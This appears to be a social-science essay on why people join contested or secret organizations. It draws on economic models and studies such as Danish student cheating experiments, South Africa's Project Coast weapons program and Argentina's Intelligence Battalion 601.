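Someone who reported 20 correct guesses out of 40 would have an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time on average, and the others 46%. Among students who practically never cheated, 53% wanted such a career, compared with about 35% of those who cheated at least half the time. The relative pass rate of honest students was therefore about 1.5, which is roughly as strong as the tendency of less morally averse people to choose jobs giving harmful advice. By the end of 2017, 155 of the students had started work. Those who worked in public administration had cheated less than the others by nearly the same margin, although the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

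### What may reverse the sorting

Opportunities for corruption may explain the difference. Hanna and Wang's model includes an extra gain that dishonest people can get from a job, which the model of immoral work leaves out. If an Indian official can collect bribes or draw a salary without turning up, the job is worth more to someone willing to do so. A Danish official has fewer such chances. This could make both patterns self-sustaining, because a corrupt service attracts dishonest applicants and a clean one deters them. However, neither study varied how corrupt the government was, and the two countries differ in many other ways, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

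The evidence on pay is more direct. Danish graduates in these fields start on about 5,000 kroner a month less in government than in private firms, whereas in many developing countries officials earn more than private-sector workers. The Danish students who gave more to charity cheated less and were more likely to want a public career. The opposite was true of those who ranked pay among the most important features of a job. Accounting for charitable giving and the importance of pay reduced the difference in cheating between students who wanted a public career and those who didn't by 30%.

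Barfort and colleagues also asked the students which sector they would choose at nine pay gaps. When private jobs paid 20,000 kroner a month more than government jobs, students who chose government had an average cheat rate of 31%, compared with 43% for those who chose private firms. The difference narrowed as government pay rose, and it reversed once government paid at least 10,000 kroner more than private firms. The answers were hypothetical, and few students chose the lower-paying sector when the gaps were very large, so the exact pay gap at which the difference reversed is uncertain.

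This seems to contradict the model of immoral work, in which a higher wage raises the cutoff and brings in people with stronger moral aversion. But the model assumes everyone values money equally. If people with weaker scruples also care more about money, a raise attracts them too, and the average recruit may become more or less scrupulous. A contested organization that needs many workers cannot easily avoid this uncertainty, because it has to pay a premium to fill its posts. One that pays poorly and offers few chances to steal would deter people who are mainly after money, but would have to find recruits who want the work for some other reason.

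## Attraction: belief in the cause

People who believe a contested organization's mission is right may feel obliged to help. These believers can have strong morals. In the model of immoral work, their moral aversion, θ, may be high, but the job's immorality, I, is zero or even negative if it is defined by their own view of the work.

An employer cannot tell believers from people with weak moral aversion by their willingness to join, but the two groups would react differently if the employer abandoned the project's stated aim. Suppose a security service recruits officers to prevent terrorist attacks and then orders them to arrest the president's rivals. For the believers, I rises sharply, and because their θ is high, they will want to refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Officers with a θ near zero have little moral reason to do so. A pay cut, by contrast, would drive out the indifferent officers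 and leave most of the believers.

Believers can react only to a betrayal they know about, though, and secrecy may hide it. They may also be committed to a nation or a leader more than to any particular aim, in which case they may accept the new orders as readily as the old ones.

### Why believers may work harder for less

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modeled what happens when workers care about their employer's mission. An employer needs a worker to carry out a project that will either succeed or fail. The worker's effort, e, equals the chance of success and costs the worker e²/2. Because the employer cannot observe effort, it pays a low fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth V to the employer. It is also worth m to the worker, apart from the bonus, and m is zero for someone who cares only about money. The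 worker chooses the effort that maximizes

e × (b + m) − e²/2

The worker chooses effort e = b + m, where b is the bonus for success and m is the value the worker places on success, so belief in the mission raises effort as much as a bonus of the same size. The employer values each success at V and keeps V − b after paying the bonus. The employer does best by setting b at (V − m)/2, or at zero if the worker values success more than the employer does.

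Suppose V is 0.6. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A believer with an m of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but works harder and succeeds 40% of the time.

The result changes if workers have good alternatives, because the employer then has to offer enough to keep them. Believers still accept a bonus smaller by m, but they work no harder than anyone else would for the same employer. The prediction that believers accept smaller bonuses is therefore more robust than the prediction that they work harder.

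In Besley and Ghatak's model, employers who compete for staff end up with workers who share their mission, because a well-matched pair has more to divide between them. Besley and Ghatak had schools, charities and public services in mind, but their model does not require the mission to be good, and they acknowledge that some ideological, religious or political missions may not benefit society. A contested organization that cannot afford the wage premium for immoral work could instead hire people who do not think the work is immoral.

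In the model, if the employer changes the mission, m and effort both fall, and they stay lower until people who prefer the new mission replace the old staff. A covert employer can avoid this loss of effort, at least for a while, by not telling its staff that the mission has changed.

### Stuffing envelopes for the other side

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to measure how much belief adds to effort, because people choose their employers and the most committed staff may have been hard workers anyway. Carpenter and Gong solved this problem in *Motivating Agents* (2013; published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2016) by assigning people to causes at random. During the 2012 US presidential election, they surveyed the political views of students at Middlebury College in Vermont. A few weeks later, 207 of them came to the laboratory to address and stuff envelopes.

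For the first 15 minutes, all the students worked unpaid on letters for the college, which measured their ability. They then had 15 minutes to prepare real campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio, on behalf of either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Some received a flat $20, and others received $20 plus 50 cents or a dollar for each letter.

| Average letters completed | Supported the candidate | Opposed the candidate |
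|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 14.65 | 6.33 |
| Flat pay plus a rate per letter | 16.57 | 11.75 |
| All students | 15.63 | 9.07 |

Students working for their own side completed 72% more letters than those assigned to the other side. Most of the gap came from refusals. About a third of the students assigned to the other side completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 assigned to their own. Among students who did some work, supporters completed only about 19% more than opponents, after adjusting for ability and other characteristics. Paying by the letter raised output by 86% among opponents and 13% among supporters, as the model predicts.

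The experiment provides stronger evidence that opposition reduces effort than that belief increases it. Both groups completed about 14 letters in the unpaid round for the college. When they later stuffed envelopes for a candidate, supporters completed slightly more and opponents far fewer. Carpenter and Gong also compared both groups with students who had weak preferences, meaning they had declined to give either candidate any of a possible $100 prize. Supporters completed 27% more letters than these students, and opponents 43% fewer. This comparison is less reliable because weak preferences were not randomly assigned. Supporters who had offered their candidate more money did not complete more letters, but they may have been unable to stuff envelopes any faster. A 15-minute round is also too short to show whether belief sustains people through years of difficult work.

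The students did not choose their candidate, so the experiment did not test attraction directly. But supporters were 1.5 times as likely as opponents to do any work. The ratio between less and more morally averse people was about the same in the market for harmful advice. Most opponents still did some work for a candidate they did not want to win.

### Selection on error

People can also believe in a cause because they have misjudged it. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on a scale where zero is neutral, but nobody knows this. Each possible recruit estimates the value with a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the estimates are unbiased. Everyone wants to do good, so people join if their estimate is positive.

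To be positive, an estimate has to be more than one standard deviation too high. About 16% of people make an error that large, and their average error is

0.242 / 0.159 = 1.53

where 0.242 is the height of the bell curve one standard deviation above its center and 0.159 is the share of the curve beyond that point. The people who join therefore believe, on average, that the project's value is −1 + 1.53, or +0.53. The project has a staff of well-meaning people, every one of whom is wrong about it.

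This is closely related to the *unilateralist's curse*, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They asked how often someone will launch a harmful initiative when any one of several well-meaning people can do so alone. If each person has a chance p of wrongly approving of it, the chance that at least one of N people does is

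1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With the figures above, the chance that at least one person mistakenly favors starting the project is about 50% for four people and 58% for five. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the estimates are not biased toward action. One mistaken founder is enough to start the project, and people who have made similar mistakes can then staff it. Some may later discover their error. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat.

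The staff will overrate a good project too. If the true value is +0.25, about 60% of people want to join and 40% think the project is harmful, so it is contested even though it is worthwhile. The joiners are right to join, but on average they put its value at about 0.90. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends acting without general consent, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor conformity. Dissidents and mavericks have done a lot of good. Selection on error is therefore a reason to expect the staff of a contested project to overrate it, but it does not prove that the project is bad.

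The same reasoning applies to danger. Suppose the project's value is its benefit minus its danger, everyone knows the benefit is 2, and the true danger is 3. People then err only in estimating the danger, and those who join put it at 1.47 on average, about half its true level. If people are equally unsure about the benefit and the danger, and their estimates of the project's value are as spread out as before, the error divides evenly. Joiners then put the benefit at 2.76 and the danger at 2.24 on average. How much a staff underestimates danger therefore depends on how uncertain the danger is. The underestimate would be small in work with a long accident record and large in work that nobody has done before.

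Far fewer people would want to join if they shared information before deciding. If possible recruits compared notes in groups of four and adopted the group's average estimate, the standard deviation of their estimates would fall to 0.5, and only 2.3% of them would want to join. Similarly, if five people could each launch the harmful project alone but agreed to abide by a majority vote, the chance that it goes ahead would fall from 58% to 3%.

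Discussion inside the project helps much less, because the people who would have disagreed are not there. If the joiners in the first example pooled their estimates, they would settle on +0.53 and feel surer of it than before. Bostrom and colleagues similarly worry that a vote among people able to carry out an initiative favors the enthusiasts, because those who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it.

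Joiners could correct for this if they knew how many people had refused. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers agents who revise their beliefs after seeing what others do. In the example, someone who knew how widely people's estimates vary, and learned that only 16% of equally well-informed people had joined, could work out that the true value was −1. This calculation is impossible in a secret project, because the project approaches few people and those who refuse cannot say so publicly.

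All of this assumes that people make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same misleading source, comparing their conclusions will not reveal the mistake, however many take part.

### Project Coast

The scientists of Project Coast had such a source in their own government. Project Coast was the secret chemical and biological weapons program that South Africa's apartheid government ran from 1981 to 1995. In *Project Coast*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Gould and Folb (2002) reconstructed the program from documents, testimony and interviews with many of the scientists.

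In the 1970s, the government began telling white South Africans that they faced a "total onslaught" directed from Moscow, with liberation movements as its local agents. Gould and Folb explain in a separate article that officials justified the program partly by the threat of chemical attacks on South African soldiers. They found no reliable evidence of such an attack on soldiers in Angola. A former head of military intelligence later called it silly to have presented the Soviets as the force behind the onslaught, and said that nobody in the military read, spoke or studied Russian.

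The military hid the work in front companies, chiefly Delta G Scientific for chemical research and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biological research. The companies could pay more than the military and let scientists stay in touch with colleagues abroad. They recruited largely through friendships. Jan Lourens, an air force engineer, joined through an old school friend, and the program's head, Wouter Basson, offered him a post that would let him continue his studies. Daan Goosen, a veterinarian who became Roodeplaat's first director, hired colleagues he trusted. Afrikaans-speaking scientists were a small community, and the real purpose of the two companies was an open secret among them.

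What the staff officially learned varied widely. The scientists signed secrecy declarations and went through security checks that should have alerted them to a military connection. Yet Lucia Steenkamp, who did AIDS research at Delta G, thought Basson was a client from the state arms company. Delta G's production manager received coded raw materials and instructions, and had to work out for himself what he was making. Another employee, Gerald Cadwell, believed the company worked on teargas until he found a bottle of lethal poison while cleaning up after a fire. He said he nearly died of shock, but he kept working there.

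The scientists at Roodeplaat knew more, including that some of their products were meant for assassinations. The reasons they later gave show how they came to terms with this. Goosen said that he and his colleagues agreed early on not to ask who the targets were. He did ask Basson for reassurance that they were "legitimate targets", meaning people who threatened the security of the apartheid state. Basson denied supplying poisons to anyone, and a judge acquitted him of all charges in 2002.

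Schalk van Rensburg, another director, oversaw research on a contraceptive vaccine. He said Basson had told him the vaccine was for women soldiers in UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement that South Africa supported. According to Goosen, the plan was to give it to black South African women without their knowledge. Van Rensburg doubted Basson's explanation, but he expected no usable result for at least ten years and thought the military could not misuse the work before then. Other scientists also told Gould and Folb that they would have prevented certain parts of their work from being used offensively. They seem to have believed that they, not the army, controlled how their work was used.

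Project Coast's stated aims were defense and crowd control, but it also made poisons for murder. Goosen's reasoning suggests why some believers did not react to this apparent betrayal. If the cause was the survival of the state, killing its enemies served the cause. Van Rensburg suspected a betrayal but told himself that it would not succeed. *Professional bodies silent on Project Coast horrors* (Health-e News, 2014) reports, citing Gould, that Van Rensburg was one of only two men from the program who applied to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission for amnesty. *The secrecy of science* (Mail & Guardian, 2003) reports that Goosen volunteered information to the commission.

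The case has serious weaknesses as evidence about attraction. The scientists explained themselves after apartheid had fallen, when saying they had sincerely feared communism made them look better than saying they had wanted a good salary, and some of them may have adopted their justifications only after they joined. Nobody interviewed a comparison group of scientists who had turned the program down. Fear of the onslaught was so common among white South Africans that many of those who stayed away probably shared it. Project Coast shows that a contested program can recruit educated people who consider its purpose legitimate, but it doesn't show how much they joined because of that belief rather than for money, friendship or research funding.

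### Whether believers take more care

One could argue that believers are less of a worry because they want the project to succeed. An accident could expose it, kill its best people or discredit the cause, so believers have more reason to prevent one than someone who is there for the pay. Besley and Ghatak's model supports this argument as long as success includes safety, because a higher m then means more effort to avoid failure.

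Selection on error weakens this argument. How much trouble people take over a safety check depends on both how likely they think an accident is and how much they would mind one. A believer who minds twice as much as a colleague but thinks an accident half as likely has no more reason to carry out the check. The colleague's estimate may well be more accurate. People who don't care whether a project does harm will join whatever they think of its value, so joining does not select the optimists among them. Danger to staff is an exception, since even selfish people avoid jobs they think will kill them. A contested project may therefore employ believers who don't see a danger to outsiders that they would mind very much, alongside indifferent colleagues who see it clearly.

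Believers may also care less about results than the objection assumes. *Political activists are not driven by instrumental motives* reports two field experiments with party supporters that cast doubt on the idea that people campaign to persuade voters or advance their careers. It concludes that the satisfaction of expressing their views is a more plausible motive. Someone who joins a cause for that satisfaction can get it without checking whether the work is going well. The comparison is loose, however, because working in a weapons laboratory is a much bigger commitment than an afternoon of canvassing.

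Believers who care about results may care only about some of them. The members of Aum Shinrikyo who released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 were devoted to their sect, whose idea of success did not include the passengers' safety. Roodeplaat's scientists could be careful about accidents without questioning the purpose of their work, which was to develop poisons to kill other people. They worked under strict rules in their most dangerous laboratory, with a nurse on duty.

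Delta G's early teargas production led to two spills and a fire, and a senior chemist described the first attempts as a horror show of incompetence. The man in charge of them had no formal qualification in chemistry, and management showed little concern for industrial safety. These failures probably had more to do with poor management and secrecy than with anyone's beliefs, but whatever commitment the staff felt did not make up for them.

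Belief in the cause is most likely to improve safety when a fault would visibly damage the mission and fixing it would hardly hinder the work, and least likely to when the fix means delay or the people at risk are outsiders. Besley and Ghatak's explanation of why public bureaucracies resist change also suggests that an employer that relies on its staff's motivation may reject a worthwhile reform because the staff dislike it. Believers who think the work is urgent may well dislike a rule that lets an inspector stop it.

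## Attraction: stalled careers and appetite for risk

Some people join a contested organization to rescue a stalled career. They don't have to believe in its cause or have unusually weak scruples. In the model of immoral work, lowering the value of someone's best alternative, u, raises the highest moral aversion, θ, at which they will accept the job. In the earlier example of a job paying 26 francs, lowering u from 15 to 11 raises that limit from 3 to 5. An organization that recruits people with poor alternatives may therefore have a staff with fairly ordinary consciences.

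### Argentina's Intelligence Battalion 601

The best evidence for this motive comes from Intelligence Battalion 601, the most powerful secret police unit of Argentina's last dictatorship. The Argentine army took charge of internal security in 1975, overthrew President Isabel Perón in March 1976 and lost power in 1983. During those years, all other army units and intelligence agencies had to pass their intelligence to the battalion. Its agents spied on citizens and kidnapped people they suspected of subversion. Most victims were held in secret detention centers, where their captors tortured and eventually killed them.

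In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Scharpf and Gläßel compared officers who served in the battalion with others who could have. They linked a membership list published by Argentina's justice ministry to the career records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 (about 3.5%) served in the battalion. Few studies of secret organizations have such a complete record of the people who did not join.

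The main predictor was how well each officer had done at the academy:

graduation rank = (position in class − 1) / (size of class − 1) × 100

The best graduate in a class scores 0 and the worst scores 100. Someone who finished 37th in a class of 145 scores 25. Academic work and military leadership made up about 80% of the final grade, and athletics and discipline made up the rest.

Officers with worse results were more likely to serve in the battalion. For an otherwise average infantry officer, the predicted chance of serving there was 2.5% at the top of the class (95% confidence interval 2% to 4%) and 9% at the bottom (5% to 14%). The chance at the bottom was 3.6 times as high, an increase of 260%, not the 360% that Scharpf and Gläßel give.

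The word "dominate" in the paper's title is a little strong, because the battalion also had many officers with good academy records. The paper's simplest estimate implies that roughly two-thirds of the battalion's officers came from the lower half of their class, which gives the lower half a relative pass rate of about 2. That is a stronger filter than weak moral aversion, which predicted willingness to give harmful advice by a factor of about 1.5.

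Scharpf and Gläßel also controlled for other differences between officers. Age on entering the academy, length of training and the literacy rate in an officer's home province made no significant difference. Infantry officers had significantly higher odds of serving, about 1.7 times those of officers outside the infantry and cavalry. Officers who had trained entirely under earlier military governments also had significantly higher odds, about twice those of officers who had trained entirely under civilian ones. Adding all these controls barely changed the estimate for graduation rank.

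### From a poor graduation to the secret police

Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern to how armies promote people. An army has many junior posts and few senior ones, and Argentina's had an *up-or-out* system, which forced officers to retire if their superiors repeatedly passed them over for promotion. Officers who graduated at the top of their academy class were much more likely to become generals, while most of those at the bottom of the class left the army at middle ranks.

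Training was one reason for this. Promotion to the highest ranks usually required a course at an institution such as the Higher War School, and officers with poor academy results rarely got a place. They also missed out on management skills that civilian employers would have paid for, so leaving the army was unattractive too. In the records, officers with worse graduation ranks were more likely to retire and also more likely to join the battalion.

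An officer in this position needed another way to impress his superiors. Commanders can judge competence fairly easily but have trouble judging loyalty, and secret police work gave officers a chance to show theirs. The work was also unpleasant enough to keep away stronger rivals, who were already heading for promotion and had little reason to put themselves through it. Scharpf and Gläßel cite research on Brazilian secret police officers who suffered from insomnia, high blood pressure and depression, all made worse because they could not talk about their work.

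Serving in the battalion seems to have helped officers' careers. They spent almost three years there on average, and many then returned to ordinary units. Some got into the Higher War School after all, and others moved to the police or civilian intelligence. Scharpf and Gläßel found that members served 16 months longer in the army and retired at higher ranks than officers with similar results from the same graduating classes. In their summary of the study, they add that the weakest graduates gained the most.

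Some of the 16 months may be an artifact of the comparison. Officers had to still be in the army to join the battalion, but the comparison group could include people who retired before they had the chance. Officers who volunteered may also have already been more determined to stay in the army. Scharpf and Gläßel argue that their figure is, if anything, too low, because the army discharged several officers implicated in the repression after the dictatorship fell.

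The battalion's leaders were more likely to place weak graduates than strong ones in Central Reunión, the department that carried out the kidnappings and killings. After officers joined the battalion, their academy results no longer predicted promotion. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that superiors with poor records preferred subordinates who would not outshine them. However, a modest link between results and promotion would have been hard to detect among only 152 officers.

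### Volunteers or people the army could spare

The records list the officers who served in the battalion but don't show which of them had asked to join. Officers could state each year where they wanted to work, and the general staff then decided. A former agent told Scharpf and Gläßel in a 2018 interview that the battalion had no special entry requirements. Weak graduates may have volunteered more often, as the theory requires. But the general staff may also have kept the best officers for more prestigious posts and sent the battalion those it could spare, or preferred loyal but mediocre officers for such sensitive work. The relative pass rate of 2 combines attraction with selection, and nobody can separate the two without a list of the officers who asked to join.

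The results also don't rule out ideology. Scharpf and Gläßel use the branch of the army as a proxy for social class and political belief, because infantry officers tended to be nationalists from poorer families and cavalry officers came from the more liberal upper class. They interpret the infantry's overrepresentation as a sign that officers without connections were more willing to join, but it could equally mean that nationalists were more willing. The link between training under a military government and membership may also reflect belief, because this training exposed cadets to counterrevolutionary doctrine. The study gives good reason to think that career pressure mattered as well as conviction, but its measures of conviction are too crude to show which mattered more.

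Graduation rank is also a rough measure of ability. It combines intellect with leadership, fitness and obedience to academy rules, and some officers had graduated almost 30 years before the battalion began its work. An officer near the bottom of his class may have been a slow learner, a poor athlete or a troublemaker, and these would make very different secret policemen. Graduation rank and all the controls together explained only a small part of the variation in membership, so many other things also influenced who joined.

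The argument should apply best where the work is repellent and promotion depends on merit. Scharpf and Gläßel expect a weaker pattern in stable, less violent regimes, where secret police work puts off fewer high performers. The pattern may be weak in a covert laboratory for the same reason. The scientists at Project Coast spent most of their days on what looked like ordinary research, for better pay than the military offered, which could attract talented scientists whose careers had not stalled.

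### The 2026 book and its critics

Scharpf and Gläßel extended their argument to coups as well as repression in *Making a Career in Dictatorship* (2026). Brown (2026), in *Forcing and detouring*, quotes their definition of career pressure as a person's fear "resulting from any impediment to their continued employment or advancement". An officer under such pressure can respond by *detouring* (volunteering for unpopular work to win over the current rulers) or by *forcing* (joining a coup in the hope that the next rulers will reward him). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), the book draws on career data for 15,000 Argentine officers and on case studies of Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Gambia under Dawda Jawara.

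Careerists may back a coup, because they are loyal to whoever can advance them, and only for as long as they expect to advance. As the political scientist Austin Matthews summarizes the book in a review, underachievers rebel when they have no other way up, and overachievers rebel when the regime keeps promoting their bloodier colleagues. A contested organization that attracts people by promising promotion therefore has to keep promoting them.

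Capable people can also face career pressure. In the University Post interview *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?* (2026), Scharpf gives the example of Weimar Germany, which had far more university graduates than suitable jobs. Many educated, ambitious young people went along with the Nazis' rise because they saw few other openings. In Argentina, the officers under pressure were weak performers because the army promoted on merit. Where promotion depends on family or connections, or where a whole profession has run out of jobs, the people under pressure may be very capable.

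The German cases also show how hard it is to tell a careerist from a believer. DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) describes two men from the book who led killing units in the *Einsatzgruppen*, the squads that murdered Jews in Eastern Europe. Waldemar Klingelhöfer was an opera singer who left the stage in 1935 for an office job in the SD, the Nazi intelligence service. Ernst Biberstein was a pastor who moved to the Ministry for Church Affairs and worked there while spying for the SD. When the ministry became dissatisfied with his work, he pursued a career in the SD and the SS, and in 1942 took command of a killing unit in Kyiv.

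Their superiors deliberately used the fear of a stalled career. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, recommended thinning the ranks from time to time so that those who remained would work harder, knowing "that their promotion is by no means guaranteed". But both men had also long been committed to the cause. Klingelhöfer had joined an antisemitic association in 1920 and later published a book about the supposed influence of Jews and Freemasons in Russia. Biberstein was one of the first Protestant pastors to join the Nazi Party. Himmler and his deputy Reinhard Heydrich personally picked both men. Ambition may explain why these two took on the killing when other Nazis did not, but two biographies without a comparison group are not enough to show this.

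Matthews makes a similar objection. He admires the Argentine data but is less persuaded that the findings carry over to Germany, the Soviet Union and Gambia, for which the book has nothing as detailed. He also points out that the book leaves open how a security service full of underperformers affects the civilians it watches. But David Kuehn, writing for the German review site Portal für Politikwissenschaft, recommends the book without reservation.

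Scharpf and Gläßel had earlier speculated that poorly qualified agents may lack the skill to identify the regime's actual opponents, and so hurt more civilians who are not opponents. International comparisons do not settle whether this is true. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret police organizations and state repression*, found that countries with a secret police had more physical repression, especially where the organization still had to build a fearsome reputation or had rivals. They did not measure who worked in it, so they could not compare services full of underachievers with services full of high performers.

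### Prison, disgrace and having little to lose

Secret and unlawful work exposes people to prison, disgrace or violence, which should deter the cautious. If it does, the staff will be more willing to take risks than the pool they came from. But people also differ in how much they stand to lose, so one person can join and another decline even if their attitudes to risk are identical.

Suppose a secret posting adds 10 to an officer's future earnings but carries a 20% chance of a scandal that would end the career he would otherwise have had. For a rising officer whose career is worth 60, the expected loss is 12, so he declines. For a stalled officer whose career is worth 20, the expected loss is 4, so he accepts. Both are neutral about risk itself, and they decide differently because the stalled officer has less to lose. An observer who saw only their decisions would mistake this for a greater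 appetite for risk.

Raising the chance of a scandal to 40% doubles the expected loss for both men, to 24 and 8, but the stalled officer still accepts. Scharpf and Gläßel similarly argue that threats of prosecution are unlikely to deter the least competent agents, who have the worst prospects elsewhere, and may even increase their share of the staff by frightening off everyone else.

Rulers can also remove much of the risk. The Hertie School's *Making a career in dictatorship* (2026) describes a "second ladder", a well-funded institution with low entry requirements whose members can expect protection from the consequences of misconduct. People who believe that promise need no particular courage to join. Klingelhöfer probably did not expect to face a court when he ordered executions in 1941. A Nuremberg tribunal sentenced him to death in 1948, but the authorities commuted the sentence and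 paroled him in 1956.

### A laboratory market with a risky employer

To find out whether attitudes to risk affect which jobs people take, researchers have to measure those attitudes separately. Carpenter, Matthews and Robbett (2015), in *Compensating Differentials in Experimental Labor Markets*, did this with 90 students at Middlebury College, where Carpenter also ran the envelope-stuffing experiment. (This Matthews is an economist, not the reviewer of the book.) In each market, two managers competed for four workers by setting a rate per correct answer, and the workers spent 15 rounds adding up numbers. The two firms were identical except that workers at the risky firm had a 25% chance each round of losing all their pay.

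Each worker lived near one firm and had to pay to commute to the other. In some markets commuting cost 100 points, a substantial part of a round's earnings, and workers did it 16% of the time. In the others it cost 10 points, and they did it 43% of the time. Comparing the two kinds of market shows what happens when workers can more easily choose which firm to work for.

The risky firm paid about 20% more when commuting was expensive and about 15% more when it was cheap. The premium shrank because the firm could fill its places with people who minded the risk less, as in the model of immoral work. Even the larger premium was too small to offset the risk, since someone who loses a quarter of their pay needs a rate a third higher to break even, and workers at the risky firm earned less on average.

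Before the market opened, the students made three choices among six lotteries, which ranged from a certain 33 points to a gamble that paid either 0 or 95. In the first choice, they knew the odds were even. In the second, they did not know the exact odds, and Carpenter and colleagues classed those who moved to a safer lottery as averse to *ambiguity*. In the third, the students received 50 points in advance and 50 was subtracted from every prize, so the final amounts were the same but the safe option now looked like a certain loss of 17. The researchers classed those who switched to a riskier lottery to avoid that loss as *loss averse*.

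The first choice, the plain measure of risk appetite, did not significantly predict who worked for the risky firm. The other two did when commuting was cheap. A worker one step further along the scale of ambiguity aversion or loss aversion was roughly 6 percentage points less likely to choose the risky firm, which attracted about a third of workers overall. (The published table labels its figures as marginal effects, which would make this 18 or 19 points, but they fit the data only as coefficients of a statistical model called a probit.)

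This evidence is weaker than it looks. The markets with cheap commuting had only 28 workers, and the analysis appears to treat their 420 decisions as if each came from a different person. Carpenter and colleagues also turned to ambiguity and losses only after the plain measure failed, although an earlier field study in Latin America had done the same when it met this problem. The experiment moderately supports the idea that people sort by their attitude to uncertainty, but it doesn't support the simpler idea that bold people take risky jobs.

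If ambiguity puts people off, it should matter more in secret organizations than in the laboratory. The students knew they had a one in four chance of losing their pay, whereas nobody joining a covert program can look up the odds of exposure.

The third lottery suggests another reason stalled officers might gamble. On average, the students took more risk when the safe option looked like a loss, though the money was the same. An officer facing discharge is in a similar position, because staying where he is means losing his career. He may accept a dangerous posting he would have refused a few years earlier, when staying put still felt safe. In that case, his appetite for risk comes from his situation, and he may become cautious again once he is promoted.

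### Pay for dangerous jobs outside the laboratory

Many field studies examine what risky jobs pay, but far fewer examine the attitudes of the people who take them. Carpenter and colleagues mention dozens if not hundreds of studies of pay for health risks, including studies of offshore oil workers and soldiers in combat. Economists often express the results as the *value of a statistical life*. For example, if 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, together they receive $10 million for one expected death.

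The estimates vary widely. Carpenter and colleagues cite one study, by Kniesner and others, whose estimates ranged from $6 million to $26 million, with the lower one statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another, by Dorman and Hagstrom, found that non-union workers on average received no premium for dangerous work and earned slightly less.

A small wage premium for dangerous jobs could mean that they attract people who mind danger less, or people with no better offer, who accept both the danger and the low pay. Wage surveys seldom include enough about individual workers to distinguish between these explanations. When Carpenter and colleagues reanalyzed their own data without the workers' attitudes and commuting costs, the estimated premium fell from 20% to 14.5%. Wage data without such details therefore cannot show whether secret or unlawful employers attract people with an appetite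 for risk.

### Risking oneself and risking others

The most important question for safety is whether people who risk their own careers are also more willing to endanger others. The experiments described so far each measure only one of these tendencies. Workers who gambled in Carpenter and colleagues' market could lose only their own pay, while participants who lied in the experiments on immoral work deprived other people of malaria treatments but risked nothing themselves. To learn whether the two tendencies go together, researchers would have to give both kinds of choice to the same people and then follow them into real jobs.

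The Argentine records cannot fill the gap because nobody measured the attitude to risk of the officers in Central Reunión. These officers also harmed others on purpose and under orders, which is different from tolerating a chance of an accident.

Whether people who accept personal risk also take risks with others' safety probably depends on why they accept it. People who underestimate the chance of getting caught are more likely to join, just as people who overrate the project are, and they may well underestimate other dangers too. Someone who enjoys danger might be as willing to take chances with a reactor as with his own life, or he might be careful whenever other people are involved. A stalled officer's decision to join when he has little to lose doesn't show how he treats risks to others. But because he joined to prove his commitment, he will be reluctant to report a fault that embarrasses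 his superiors.

Reporting a fault or refusing an order can end a career. A secret organization may treat a complaint as disloyalty, so the people willing to do either may be those with the greatest appetite for risk. Cautious careerists might handle dangerous materials carefully but say nothing when the project as a whole became unsafe.

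## Selection: how secret organizations choose recruits

A secret organization cannot advertise, so even people who would be willing to join usually can't until a member approaches them. Everyone the member approaches learns that the organization exists.

Suppose each person who learns of a project has a 1% chance of exposing it. If the project fills 50 posts and nobody refuses, the chance that at least one person exposes it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If only one person in three accepts, the recruiters have to approach 150 people, and the chance rises to 78%. Recruiters therefore do best to approach people who will probably accept and who would keep quiet if they refused, though such people are not necessarily good at the work.

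Rebels and conspirators have to choose recruits more carefully than organizations that belong to a ruling government, which have less to fear from a bad choice. Argentina's Battalion 601, for example, was a government unit that had no special entry requirements and took officers whom the army already knew.

### Friends, costly signs and gradual disclosure

Secret organizations usually recruit friends and relatives. The sociologist Bonnie Erickson argued in a 1981 article, *Secret Societies and Social Structure*, that danger forces secret groups to recruit people they trust, through relationships that existed before the group did. Those relationships then limit what the group can become. Project Coast's recruitment among friends fits this description.

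Friends tend to be alike, so recruiting through friends should bring in people like the founders, but the effect fades as an organization grows. Suppose that 20% of potential recruits are of a certain type, and that half of their friends are of the same type. If everyone has the same number of friends, an eighth of other people's friends are of that type. When founders who are all of the type recruit friends at random, and those recruits do the same, the type makes up 50% of the first wave, 31% of the second and 24% of the third. New recruits therefore become more like the pool as the organization grows, unless members vouch only for friends who think as they do.

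Recruiters who have to consider strangers can look for signs of commitment that an impostor would find hard to fake. Thomas Hegghammer's 2013 article *The Recruiter's Dilemma* examines this in al-Qaeda in Saudi Arabia in the early 2000s. The group's recruiters had to find volunteers without letting in government agents, and a record of fighting abroad was better evidence than a declaration of belief, which anyone could make.

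The value of a sign depends on how much more often genuine recruits can show it than impostors can. Suppose that one volunteer in ten is an informer, and that 60% of genuine volunteers but only 5% of informers can show a record of combat. If recruiters accept only volunteers with such a record, fewer than one in a hundred of those they accept will be an informer. But they will also turn away 40% of the genuine volunteers, and everyone they accept will have experience of violence, although the test was meant to measure trustworthiness.

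Organizations can also reveal their purpose gradually. A recruit starts with harmless work, and recruiters watch how he reacts to a small secret before trusting him with a larger one. If he objects early, he knows little that could hurt the organization.

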